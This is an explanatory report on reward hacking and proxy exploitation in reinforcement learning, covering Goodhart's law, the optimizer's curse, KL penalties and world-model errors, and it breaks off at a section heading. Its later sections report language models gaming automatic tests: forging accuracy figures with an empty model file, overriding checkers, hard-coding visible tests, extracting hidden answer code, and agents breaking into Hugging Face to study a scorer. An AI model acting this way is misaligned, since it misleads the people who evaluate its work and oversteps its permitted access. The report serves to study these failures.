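# Reward hacking and proxy exploitation in reinforcement learning, offline RL, simulators and world models

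## What a proxy is and where it appears in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains computer systems by trial and error. A system acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher next time. The intended objective is what the system's designers want, whether or not anyone can measure it. It is often vague, slow to check or expensive to observe, so in practice they train the system on a proxy, a stand-in such as a formula, a learned judge or a simulated world. Proxies have errors, and when an error raises the score, training can steer the system towards it, so that the score climbs while progress on the intended objective stalls or reverses. This is called proxy exploitation, and its best-known form is reward hacking, in which the faulty proxy is the reward.

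### The basic concepts

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of trained systems that surprised their makers, explains reinforcement learning with the example of a home robot that learns to put away a mug. At each step the robot is in some state, which includes the positions of its arm and the mug. It then takes an action, such as closing its gripper or moving its arm. The policy, π, is the rule that chooses the robot's actions, and in current systems it is usually a neural network. The transition model, T, gives the probability of each possible next state after a given action in a given state, such as how likely the mug is to slip. The reward function, R, assigns a number to each state and action, which is positive when the mug reaches the sink and negative when it breaks.

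Learning aims at the return, the sum of rewards over a whole attempt (an episode), with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 adds 9 to the return if it arrives after one step and 7.29 if it arrives after three. Rewards matter up to roughly 1/(1−γ) steps ahead, which is ten steps at γ = 0.9 and a hundred at γ = 0.99. A value function estimates the return that will follow from a state, or from taking a particular action in a state. The second kind is written Q.

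Language models fit the same scheme. The state is the text so far, the action is the next piece of text, and the policy is the language model itself. Often the only reward comes at the end, when something scores the finished answer.

Training usually starts from existing behaviour, the reference policy, and researchers need a measure of how far it has moved since. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For each action it takes the logarithm of the new probability over the old one, then averages these logarithms using the new probabilities as weights:

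KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(a) ln[π(a)/π_ref(a)]

Suppose the reference policy carries the mug carefully nine times in ten and quickly once in ten. A trained policy that does each half the time has a KL divergence from the reference of 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A policy that always carries the mug quickly has a divergence of ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. If the reference policy never carried the mug quickly, both divergences would be infinite. The measure is not symmetric, and swapping the two policies in the first case gives 0.37 nats. It gauges optimisation pressure, meaning how far optimisation has moved the policy from where it began, but not whether the change was an improvement.

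### Where a substitute can enter

A policy's expected return depends on which rewards are on offer and on how often the policy collects them. Bhamidipaty and colleagues, in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), write this standard identity as a product of the two, summed over all states and actions:

J(π) = Σ R(s,a) · F(s,a)

Here F(s,a) is the discounted visit count, the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with a visit at step t weighted by γᵗ. It depends on the policy and the transition model, but not on the reward function.

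Suppose reaching the sink gives a reward of 10 and breaking the mug gives −20, with either event ending the episode. A careful carry takes three steps and never fails. A quick carry takes one step, but the mug slips and breaks one time in ten. At γ = 0.9, the careful carry has a discounted visit count of 0.729 at the sink and an expected return of 7.29. The quick carry has discounted visit counts of 0.81 at the sink and 0.09 at the breakage, for an expected return of 8.1 − 1.8 = 6.3, so the robot should carry the mug carefully.

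If the designer forgets the penalty for breakage, the visits stay the same, but the quick carry scores 8.1 and comes out ahead. The quick carry can also score too high when the reward is correct but the robot trains in a simulator whose gripper never slips. Every quick carry reaches the sink there, so the score is 9.

The last possibility is that the reward and physics are correct but the return is calculated wrongly. Many methods estimate the return directly with a value function instead of working out the visit counts. Suppose the estimate comes from a fixed dataset with only five quick carries. There is a 59% chance that none of the five ended in a breakage, in which case the average recorded return is again 9, while the true value is 6.3.

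In each version, the proxy gives the careful carry its correct score of 7.29, and its only error is that it scores the other action too high. A policy that maximises the proxy score picks that other action, because maximising favours overestimated actions.

How an error spreads depends on whether it is in the reward function or the transition model. Expected return is linear in the reward function, so a wrong reward for an event affects the return in proportion to how often the policy causes that event. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* stresses that expected return is not linear in the transition model. A wrong transition early in an episode sends the simulated robot into states it would not have reached in reality, which changes every later visit count.

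### Five kinds of proxy

Designers accept these risks because the real objective is often impractical to measure. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of an office-cleaning robot. The best test of its work might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours, but nobody can provide that judgment for every training example. Visible dirt on the floor is easy to check but can mislead, since a robot rewarded for seeing no mess could close its eyes instead of cleaning.

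When a formula is too crude, a reward model can replace it. A reward model is a network that learns from human or machine preferences to score outputs. It can capture things no one knows how to write down, but Amodei et al. pointed out that a learned reward over a high-dimensional space can be hacked if its values are far too high along even one dimension.

Simulators save time and hardware. In *Noise and the reality gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) evolved controllers for a small two-wheeled robot using artificial evolution, which keeps and varies the highest-scoring candidates. One obstacle-avoidance run required 1,000 evaluations of two twenty-second trials each, or about eleven hours of robot time. The simulated version took about forty minutes on a workstation of the day.

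A world model does the same job without hand-written physics. *RENEW* (2026), a paper on repairing such models, describes the usual procedure, in which a network is trained on recorded transitions by maximum likelihood, meaning that it learns to give the observed next states the highest probability it can. A policy can then train on sequences the model generates, without touching the real environment. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, in *World Models* (2018), trained a game-playing agent this way and found that it could learn strategies that worked only in the learned model of the game.

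Offline reinforcement learning learns from a fixed dataset, without new interaction. The policy that produced the dataset is called the behaviour policy, and here it serves as the reference policy. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that a new policy queries a learned transition model at the states that the new policy visits, which can differ from the states in the data. A value function has the same problem when it has to rate actions the behaviour policy rarely or never took. Inputs unlike the data a learned proxy was fitted to are called out-of-distribution, and the proxy's output on them is largely a guess.

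| Proxy | What it replaces | How it comes about | What the policy does to it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward or test | The intended objective | A designer writes a formula or program that scores behaviour | Satisfies the formula by a route the designer did not foresee | The cleaning robot imagined by Amodei and colleagues closes its eyes and so sees no mess. |
| Reward model | Human judgement of each output | A network learns to predict which outputs people prefer | Drifts towards outputs that the network overrates | In 2017 researchers at the AI company OpenAI saw a robot hand stop between camera and object, so that it only appeared to grasp. |
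| Offline value function | The return an action would really bring | A network fits a fixed dataset, partly against its own estimates for later states | Chooses actions that the data barely cover and the network overrates | Five lucky quick carries give that action a value of 9 instead of 6.3. |
| Physics simulator | The real transition model | Engineers write equations of motion and set the constants from measurements | Relies on regularities that exist only in the simulation | A controller bred by Jakobi and colleagues circled its arena on exact ninety-degree turns, which the real robot could not reproduce. |
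| World model | The real transition model | A network learns to predict the next state from recorded transitions | Steers into states where the prediction is wrong and the return looks high | The agent in *World Models* found a way to move that put out fireballs in the learned game. |

A single training run often contains several proxies. A walking robot may learn in a simulator from a hand-written reward, with a learned value function guiding each update. Some world models combine two proxies by predicting rewards as well as states. When a policy trained this way fails on the real task, the failure alone is not enough to identify which proxy caused it.

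### Where the names come from

The oldest name for the problem with proxies, Goodhart's law, comes from economics. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that any regularity found in past statistics tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its best-known wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that the law concerns real regularities that hold only under the institutions in force when the data was collected, though it is commonly misread as depending on spurious ones. Amodei and colleagues give an example with a cleaning robot. Under ordinary conditions, the robot's success may track how much bleach it uses, but once bleach use becomes the target, the robot pours bleach down the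 drain.

Roboticists encountered the problem when using simulators. In the early 1990s, Rodney Brooks thought programs that worked on simulated robots would almost certainly fail on real ones. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey used the phrase "reality gap" in the title of a 1995 paper, and their results were more encouraging than Brooks had predicted, at least for a simple robot and a simulation with realistic noise. The usual term today is "sim-to-real gap".

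*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* established "reward hacking" as a topic in AI safety in 2016, when it listed it among five practical research problems. The paper described reward hacking as a generalisation of wireheading, a problem already studied in theoretical work, in which a system tampers with the physical or digital machinery that computes its reward.

"Model exploitation" was the last of these terms to become standard. According to Bhamidipaty and colleagues, researchers in control and robotics had long used the terms "model bias" and "compounding error", and the verb "exploit" was used in this sense as early as 1996. The full phrase became common only after Ha and Schmidhuber's work of 2018 and a 2019 paper by Janner and colleagues. In 2021, *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* described model exploitation as a well-known difficulty of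 learning with models.

These communities worked largely apart. Bhamidipaty and colleagues identify several independently developed concepts that overlap with model exploitation, including the sim-to-real gap and planner overfitting, where a planner finds false shortcuts in a learned model. They offer their own 2026 theory as a formal link to reward hacking. Much of the evidence was never published. Dharna and colleagues write that researchers have shared such cases mainly as cautionary tales and amusing anecdotes. The separation was not complete, however, since the 2020 offline RL tutorial treats uncertainty estimates as a remedy for both learned models and value-based methods.

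This report uses "proxy exploitation" as the general term. It is called "reward hacking" when the flawed proxy is a reward function, a test or a reward model, and "model exploitation" when the proxy is a simulator or a world model. Only the general term covers an action that an offline value function overrates. The word "model" can also be confusing because a world model stands in for the environment, a reward model stands in for a judge, and a language model under training is the policy.

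Proxy exploitation occurs when optimisation raises the proxy's score through the proxy's errors, without a matching improvement in the intended objective. Surprising behaviour alone is not a sign of it. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move so odd that onlookers suspected its operator had made a mistake, but the program was rewarded for winning, which was its intended task, and the move helped it win. A flawed proxy does not always lead to exploitation either. *Dream-MPC* (2026), which describes a method that plans inside a learned model, reports small differences between predicted and actual returns over thirty test episodes of one simulated balancing task, and suggests that a short planning horizon and replanning at every step may explain this.

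## Why choosing by an imperfect score favours its errors

In the mug example, five lucky recordings made the quick carry look better than it was, so the robot chose it. If the five recordings had been unlucky instead, the robot would have stayed with the careful carry and the error would have done no harm. Picking the highest score favours errors that raise an option's score over errors that lower it, even when the scores are right on average.

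### Noisy estimates and the optimizer's curse

Take n options with true values μ₁, …, μₙ, and suppose an analyst has an unbiased estimate of each, v₁, …, vₙ, meaning that the errors average to zero. The highest estimate is always at least as high as the estimate for the option that is truly best. Averaging over the noise gives the maximum inequality:

E[max vᵢ] ≥ max E[vᵢ] = max μᵢ

The two sides are equal only if the truly best option always has the highest estimate. If noise can put another option ahead of it, the highest estimate exceeds max μᵢ on average. The chosen option's true value is at most max μᵢ, so its estimate exceeds its true value, on average, by at least the gap in the inequality.

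Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They studied decision analysis, in which analysts estimate the value of several projects and recommend the one with the highest estimate. In their simplest case, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision maker expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. The choice is fine because no better option exists, but the expectation is too high.

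The disappointment shrinks when the true values are further apart, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) fixes an error in their original simulation. With a gap of one standard deviation between neighbouring true values, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54, not the original 0.22. With a gap of two, the analyst picks the best option 92% of the time and the average disappointment is still 0.21. The disappointment grows with the number of options, and when all are equally good it rises from 0.85 with three to about 2.0 with thirty and 2.5 with a hundred.

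Reinforcement learning compares far more candidates than an analyst does, and the inequality applies to any proxy score. *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Fakoor, Mueller and colleagues, 2021) uses it to explain why value functions drift upwards when they learn from their own maximum estimates. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) applies it to policies that look better in a sample of simulated worlds than they really are.

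### When an inflated score does harm

Choosing by score can still help even when the winning score is inflated. Suppose each option's true value comes from a standard normal distribution, its score is that value plus an independent standard normal error, and a designer picks the highest score out of 100. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, and the highest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so the winner scores about 3.5 on average. True value and error have the same variance, so on average each contributes half of the winning score, and the winner's true value averages about 1.8. That is well below its score, but a random pick would average zero, and picking by true value would average only 2.5.

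A designer who knows how much the values and errors vary can correct the inflation by halving every score. This is a Bayesian estimate, which pulls noisier scores further towards the average. Smith and Winkler's paper *The optimizer's curse* proposed a remedy of this kind. The statistics blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) reports that the blogger co-wrote an overlapping paper, which appeared a year later and also used hierarchical Bayesian analysis. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) proves that, if the assumed distribution of true values is correct, choosing by the Bayesian estimate removes the average disappointment and never leads to worse choices on average.

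Halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged, but the ranking can change when some scores are noisier than others, because noisier scores shrink more. A score of 4 whose error has a standard deviation of 2 shrinks to 0.8, while a score of 3 whose error has a standard deviation of 1 shrinks to 1.5 and becomes the better choice.

A fault in the scoring could also give each option a one in 1,000 chance of receiving a score of 20, whatever its true value. If the pool contains an option with this faulty score, that option wins, even though its true value is zero on average.

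| Options | Winner's score, no faults | Winner's true value, no faults | Chance of a fault in the pool | Winner's score, with faults | Winner's true value, with faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1% | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 10% | 5.1 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 63% | 14.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | over 99.9% | 20.0 | near 0 |

Without faults, the score overstates the true value of the chosen option, but searching more options always finds a better one. With faults, the true value peaks at between 100 and 200 options and then falls, while the average score keeps rising, so a designer who watched only the score would miss the decline. Testing the proxy on a small sample would not help much either, since nine in ten samples of 100 options contain no fault.

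Even with 10,000 options, the winner is no worse than a random pick. It would be worse only if the faults favoured bad options. If every faulty option were truly worth −5, the winner out of 1,000 would be worth about −2.3 on average.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, argue that training a language model against a reward model is much like picking from a pool of this kind. They treat the true rewards of the possible responses as independent normal variables with standard deviation σ, which the designer can learn about only through M comparisons between pairs of responses. A policy within K nats of the reference policy can then improve the true reward by at most

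σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Data limits the gain because a response that appears in no comparison is, as far as anyone can tell, average. The limit rises slowly. With p = 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it from 3.9σ to 5.4σ. This explains why gains level off under heavy optimisation, but an upper limit does not by itself imply that the true reward will fall.

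### Four Goodhart effects

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimising a proxy can break the relationship between the proxy and the goal.

In the regressional effect, selecting for a high score also selects for noise. The example without faults is a case of this. Manheim and Garrabrant consider the effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone, and calls the regressional effect the easiest of the four to address, because a Bayesian correction deals with it.

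In the extremal effect, selection reaches cases where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. The faulty scores are an example. The expected true value is half the score for ordinary scores, but zero at a score of 20. A designer who had learned the halving rule from ordinary options would expect a faulty option with a score of 20 to be worth 10. *Embedded Agency* compares the regressional effect to interpolation and the extremal effect to extrapolation.

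Manheim and Garrabrant describe two versions of the extremal effect. One is a change of regime, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. The other comes from a proxy that is too simple. Suppose the true value of doing x units of something is x − x²/10, and the designer has seen only values of x between 0 and 1. A straight-line score equal to x is never off by more than 0.1 in that range. But the true value peaks at x = 5 and falls to zero at x = 10, where the score is 10.

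The causal effect arises when someone changes the proxy without changing whatever made it a good sign of the goal. For example, a teacher can raise students' grades by altering them, but the students learn nothing from this. The cleaning robot that pours bleach down the drain makes the same kind of mistake. For language models, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers may tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model could learn to reward length, and optimisation would then produce longer answers that are no better.

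The adversarial effect requires another agent with its own goals. In a story from colonial India, which may not be true, the British authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes this effect as unlikely in its experiments because the models were too weak to plan such a strategy. It warns that its results might not hold for models that could.

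Several effects can occur together. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that the scheme's "adversarial" category is too broad to be very useful, and that the regressional effect does not seem to be what Goodhart's law was originally about. The second objection has some merit, because Goodhart wrote about regularities that collapse, while in the example without faults a higher score always predicts a higher true value.

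Even there, however, selection weakens the correlation between score and true value. It is 0.71 across all options but only about 0.29 among those scoring above 3.5, because selection leaves little variation in the scores. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) uses the term "benign" for this case, where the correlation goes to zero as selection gets stricter but the true value keeps rising.

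### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

Developers of language models usually try to limit proxy exploitation with a penalty on KL divergence. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training against a reward model, the policy maximises

E[U] − β KL(π‖π₀)

where U is the proxy reward, π₀ is the reference policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each output by e^(U/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. A smaller β means more optimisation pressure.

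Write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. If V and X are independent and standard normal, the best policy raises the average of each by 1/β and is 1/β² nats from the reference. At β = 0.5, that distance is 4 nats, the average proxy reward is 4 and the average true value is 2, so half of the apparent gain is real, as in the example without faults.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show how much this depends on the size of rare errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential, or formally if

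e^(tx) P(X > x) → ∞ for every t > 0

Power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed. If the true value V and the error X are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the true value without limit. If the error makes the proxy reward heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while being almost identical to the reference policy and no better than it. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart".

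The proof works by slightly raising the probability of very high proxy rewards. Suppose that under the reference policy the proxy reward exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for x of at least 1, so its average is 1.5. A new policy raises the chance of a reward above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred. Rewards in that range average 1,500, so the average reward rises by about 15, while the KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.15 nats.

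The same gain takes an even smaller change in the policy if it comes from further out in the tail. Raising the chance of a reward above a million from 10⁻¹⁸ to one in 100,000 adds about 15 to the average reward but changes the policy by only 0.0003 nats. If the reward were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, raising its average by 15 would take a change of at least 112.5 nats. A change of 0.0003 nats cannot move the average of a light-tailed true value by much, so nearly all of the gain is error.

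This result holds even when the error depends on the true value. It assumes that the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state, and that the reward depends only on the final state. Both assumptions hold for a language model that receives a score for its finished text.

The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy reward and the KL divergence would both keep growing, which would still allow real gains. Bounding the reward prevents the catastrophe but can create other problems. For example, a trading system with capped rewards has no incentive to distinguish large gains or losses from even larger ones.

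A KL penalty can fail in practice even when the proxy's error is bounded. With the KL penalty applied to the pool with faulty scores of 20, half of the optimal policy's outputs are already faulty at β ≈ 2.8, and the average true value never exceeds about 0.22 for any β above 0.1. Picking the best of 100 by the same proxy reached 1.6, with a KL divergence of at most 3.6 nats. Picking the best depends only on the order of the scores, so a score of 20 counts no more than one just above the runner-up, whereas the penalised policy depends on their size. The harm from a given error therefore depends on the method of optimisation as well as the amount of optimisation pressure.

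Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, produce heavy-tailed scores. They scored 30,000 random strings with each model and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, except that the larger model's results on random strings were ambiguous.

They also searched directly for strings that the larger model overrated. Using the best of them 1% of the time would have required about 13 nats and raised the reward by only about 0.02. This is evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those two models, though the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts and other reward models may differ.

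### Why independence matters

Light-tailed errors are not enough to make reward models like these safe to optimise hard. In experiments with reward models, the true reward often falls once optimisation passes a certain point. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this happens because the error depends on the true value.

The weight e^(U/β) in the formula for the best policy is the product of e^(V/β), which favours valuable outputs, and e^(X/β), which favours overrated ones. If V and X are independent, the second factor has no effect on the true value V, and the first can only raise it. If overrated outputs tend to be bad, the second factor lowers the true value, possibly by more than the first raises it.

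For normally distributed values and errors, this is easy to calculate. Let V have variance a, X have variance b, and their covariance be c. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* shows that options scoring above a high threshold m have an average true value of about

m (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

The paper assumes that a is larger than b, which keeps this positive. If the error varies more than the true value, this can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the scores have the same spread as in the example without faults, and the winner out of 100 still scores about 3.5, but its average true value is −0.9. A designer could detect this problem early, because here the score and the true value are negatively correlated from the start.

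A counterexample from Kwa and colleagues would be much harder to detect. The true value is standard normal. The score has a normal error with a variance of 4 when the true value is between −1 and 1, and is exact otherwise. The error averages zero at every true value and has light tails, so the proxy would pass most ordinary checks.

Yet among options scoring above 6, fewer than one in a million have a true value outside that middle band, because a score that high is far more likely to come from a large error than from a true value of 6. The average true value never rises above about 1, however strict the selection becomes. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but a direct calculation gives 1, since options near the top of the band need a slightly smaller error. With either limit, the example shows that unbiased, light-tailed errors do not guarantee continued improvement unless they are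 also independent of the true value.

When errors depend on the true value, choosing by score can also be worse than ignoring the score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong one, where it harms the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case of the strong law in which the true value averages 1 and cannot go below 0, and the options with the largest errors tend to have the lowest true values. For options scoring above a very high threshold m, the average true value falls roughly as 1/m^(b−1), where b now sets how quickly the tail of the errors thins out and the smallest possible error is 1. With b = 3 and a threshold of 100, the average is about 0.0001.

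At that threshold, lighter tails are worse, because b = 5 gives about 0.00000001. This reverses the usual pattern for independent errors, where heavier tails do more damage. The tails of a reward model's scores are therefore not enough to tell how safe the model is to optimise. One also needs to know what the overrated outputs are like, which the scores alone do not show.

### Errors grow where the proxy has no data

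In the examples so far, optimisation picks from a fixed pool of options. Training also changes what the policy does, which takes it to out-of-distribution inputs. Training therefore optimises for high scores on inputs where the score has larger errors.

Fakoor and colleagues use the maximum inequality to explain this for value functions. Even if the errors average zero, the highest estimate tends to be too high, and the excess grows with the variance of the errors. That variance may be much larger for actions that are rare in the data, because the network has to extrapolate. When this happens, one of those actions is likely to have the highest estimate.

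Suppose a policy chooses the action with the highest estimated value from ten actions that are all truly worth zero. Nine are common in the data, and their estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The tenth is rare, and its error has a standard deviation of 1. The policy chooses the rare action about 44% of the time, and including that action raises the average estimate of the chosen action from 0.15 to 0.48.

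So far the policy loses nothing, because the actions are equally good. In practice, rare actions may well be worse. If a competent person or policy produced the data, it will have avoided actions it knew to be bad, so those actions have the fewest records and the largest errors. This is one way errors can depend on true values even when the noise in each estimate is unbiased.

If the rare action is truly worth −0.5, the policy still picks it about 26% of the time. With ten such actions alongside the nine common ones, the policy picks a bad action about 95% of the time. A robot that can set each of its joints to any angle has far more than ten untried actions.

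## Rewards and tests written by hand

The computer calculates a handwritten reward exactly as the designer wrote it, on every input, so any error comes from what the designer left out of the intended objective. An offline value function, by contrast, overrates rare actions because its data contain too few of them.

### A boat race scored by targets

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a policy trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people think the aim is to finish the race quickly, ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, and the researchers assumed that a policy with a high score would also race well.

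The policy instead steered the boat into a lagoon, where it turned in a wide circle and knocked over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20% more than human players on average, and more than it could have scored by completing the course normally.

DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, describes the targets as a shaping reward, meaning a reward for steps on the way to a goal. Shaping makes learning easier, because a boat that steers at random will almost never reach the finish line, but it can also change which policy is best. Suppose each target is worth one point and a full race passes twenty of them. A boat that hits three targets per circle exceeds the racing boat's score on its seventh circle, and its lead grows for as long as the game runs.

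Some shaping rewards avoid this. In potential-based shaping, the designer gives each position s a number Φ(s), such as the distance covered along the course, and pays γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for a move from s to s′. When these payments are discounted and added up over T steps, the middle terms cancel, leaving

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

A boat that returns to its starting point after k steps has earned a total shaping reward of (γᵏ − 1)Φ(s₀). This is zero without discounting and, if Φ is positive, negative with it, so the boat gains nothing by circling. The designer still has to supply a correct reward for finishing, because shaping only helps the policy find it.

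### Three ways to leave something out

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied such failures systematically in four simulated environments: road traffic with a few self-driving cars, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. For each, they wrote a "true reward" to represent the intended objective. They trained policies on nine deliberately flawed proxies and measured both the proxy and true rewards.

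They sorted the flaws into three kinds. In misweighting, the proxy includes the right quantities but gives them the wrong weights, such as a traffic reward that counts both commuting time and acceleration but penalises acceleration too lightly. In ontological misspecification, the proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same concept, such as average speed in place of commuting time. In misspecification of scope, the proxy covers too small an area or period. For example, if a city monitors speeds only on its highways, a policy can push congestion onto local streets.

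Where a ramp joins a highway, a higher average speed does not always mean shorter commuting times. Suppose ten cars are travelling at 30 metres per second and would have to slow to 25 to let an eleventh car in. The average speed of all eleven is 25 metres per second if the car joins, but about 27.3 if it stays parked on the ramp. Over three kilometres, blocking the ramp saves the ten drivers 20 seconds each but leaves the eleventh stuck.

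Pan and colleagues found that only the larger networks in their simulation stopped the self-driving car on the ramp, while smaller ones let it merge. Stopping the car raised the average speed but also the average commuting time.

Increasing the size of the network lowered the true reward on five of the nine proxies. On four of those the drop was sudden, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. A designer who tested small policies and extrapolated the trend would have had little warning. In Riverraid, longer training on a proxy that underpenalised jerky movement also lowered the true reward, after first improving it. In the traffic simulation, finer control over acceleration left the proxy score about the same but lowered the true reward.

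The five failures are not equally convincing. In the insulin case, larger networks protected patients better against dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because they define the true reward as the patient's costs, but many patients would choose the safer treatment anyway. The rate of five failures in nine also isn't an estimate of how often hand-written rewards fail in practice, since the researchers wrote these proxies to be wrong.

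A proxy can correlate with the true reward and still be a bad one to optimise. In most of the cases that Pan and colleagues checked, the correlation was clearly positive, even where optimising the proxy reduced the true reward. Only the merging case with average speed had a negative correlation. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each of the three detectors scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks, where guessing would score 50%.

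### Language models and automatic tests

These simulated policies were small, and their designers could read the whole reward in a line or two. Language models that learn to program often get their reward from automatic tests, which are also written by people but have many more parts. A test suite checks a program on a limited set of inputs. The score also depends on the scoring script, the files around it and the format of the submission, and a mistake in any of these can reward the model for work it has not done. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that developers began to encounter reward hacking as they turned to reinforcement learning for tasks such as software development.

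*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often 13 language models take such shortcuts. The models could run code and edit files, and their tasks were to clean data, search logs, speed up programs or reconstruct lost records. Every task could be solved honestly, and the instructions did not mention cheating.

Thaman sorts the shortcuts into six classes. A model may special-case the visible tests, so that its program works only on the inputs it expects. It may alter the scoring, for example by changing how the code measures a result. It may use answers left near the task by mistake, or skip required steps and forge their output. It may also submit something that passes a format check but has no real content, or try to disrupt the scoring.

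Forged or skipped steps were the most common type of exploit, at 31%. When asked to train and evaluate a classifier, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1-Zero invented plausible accuracy figures and submitted them with an empty model file, which the automatic check accepted. In its written reasoning, the model described this as prioritizing a valid submission when time was short. When models showed their reasoning, 72% of exploits came with an explicit justification.

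DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest exploit rate of the 13 models, at 13.9%, compared with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3. The two models share an architecture and were first trained on the same data. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero only by reinforcement learning. Thaman treats the gap as strong evidence that reinforcement learning is associated with exploits, but not as proof that it causes them, because the models differ in all of their later training.

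The gap is too large to be due to chance. Thaman's confidence intervals run from 0.1% to 2.6% for V3 and from 10.0% to 18.5% for R1-Zero, which fits roughly 2 exploits for V3 and 38 for R1-Zero in 275 scored runs each. The breakdown by task type is less reliable. Thaman reports rates between 0.4% and 0.8% for V3 on each of four types, but with the stated number of runs, a single exploit in one type would give a rate above 1%.

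*Countdown-Code* (2026) comes closer to isolating the cause, because it follows the same models through successive stages of training. The researchers first trained models on example solutions, then used reinforcement learning to train them on a number puzzle whose checker they could override. They measured cheating on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had a cheating rate of 3% after training on the example solutions and 17% after reinforcement learning. The models overrode the checker in training but hard-coded visible tests on HumanEval, so they had learned something more general than one trick. Thaman also cites work by the AI company Anthropic in which learned hacking spread to sabotage-like behaviour.

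### One model with three time horizons

Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. METR, a research organisation, estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same tools (METR, 2026). It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

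| How METR treats the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | What the treatment assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model could not have done those tasks honestly. |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The remaining tasks are a fair sample. |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Cheating on a task shows the ability to do it. |

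METR considers none of the three figures robust. The lowest could be an underestimate, because a model that cheats may have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The highest figure is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR instead relied on other benchmarks and the general trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its competitors.

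In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigators thought the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" (quoted in SC Media UK, *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*).

### What exploit rates show about a trend

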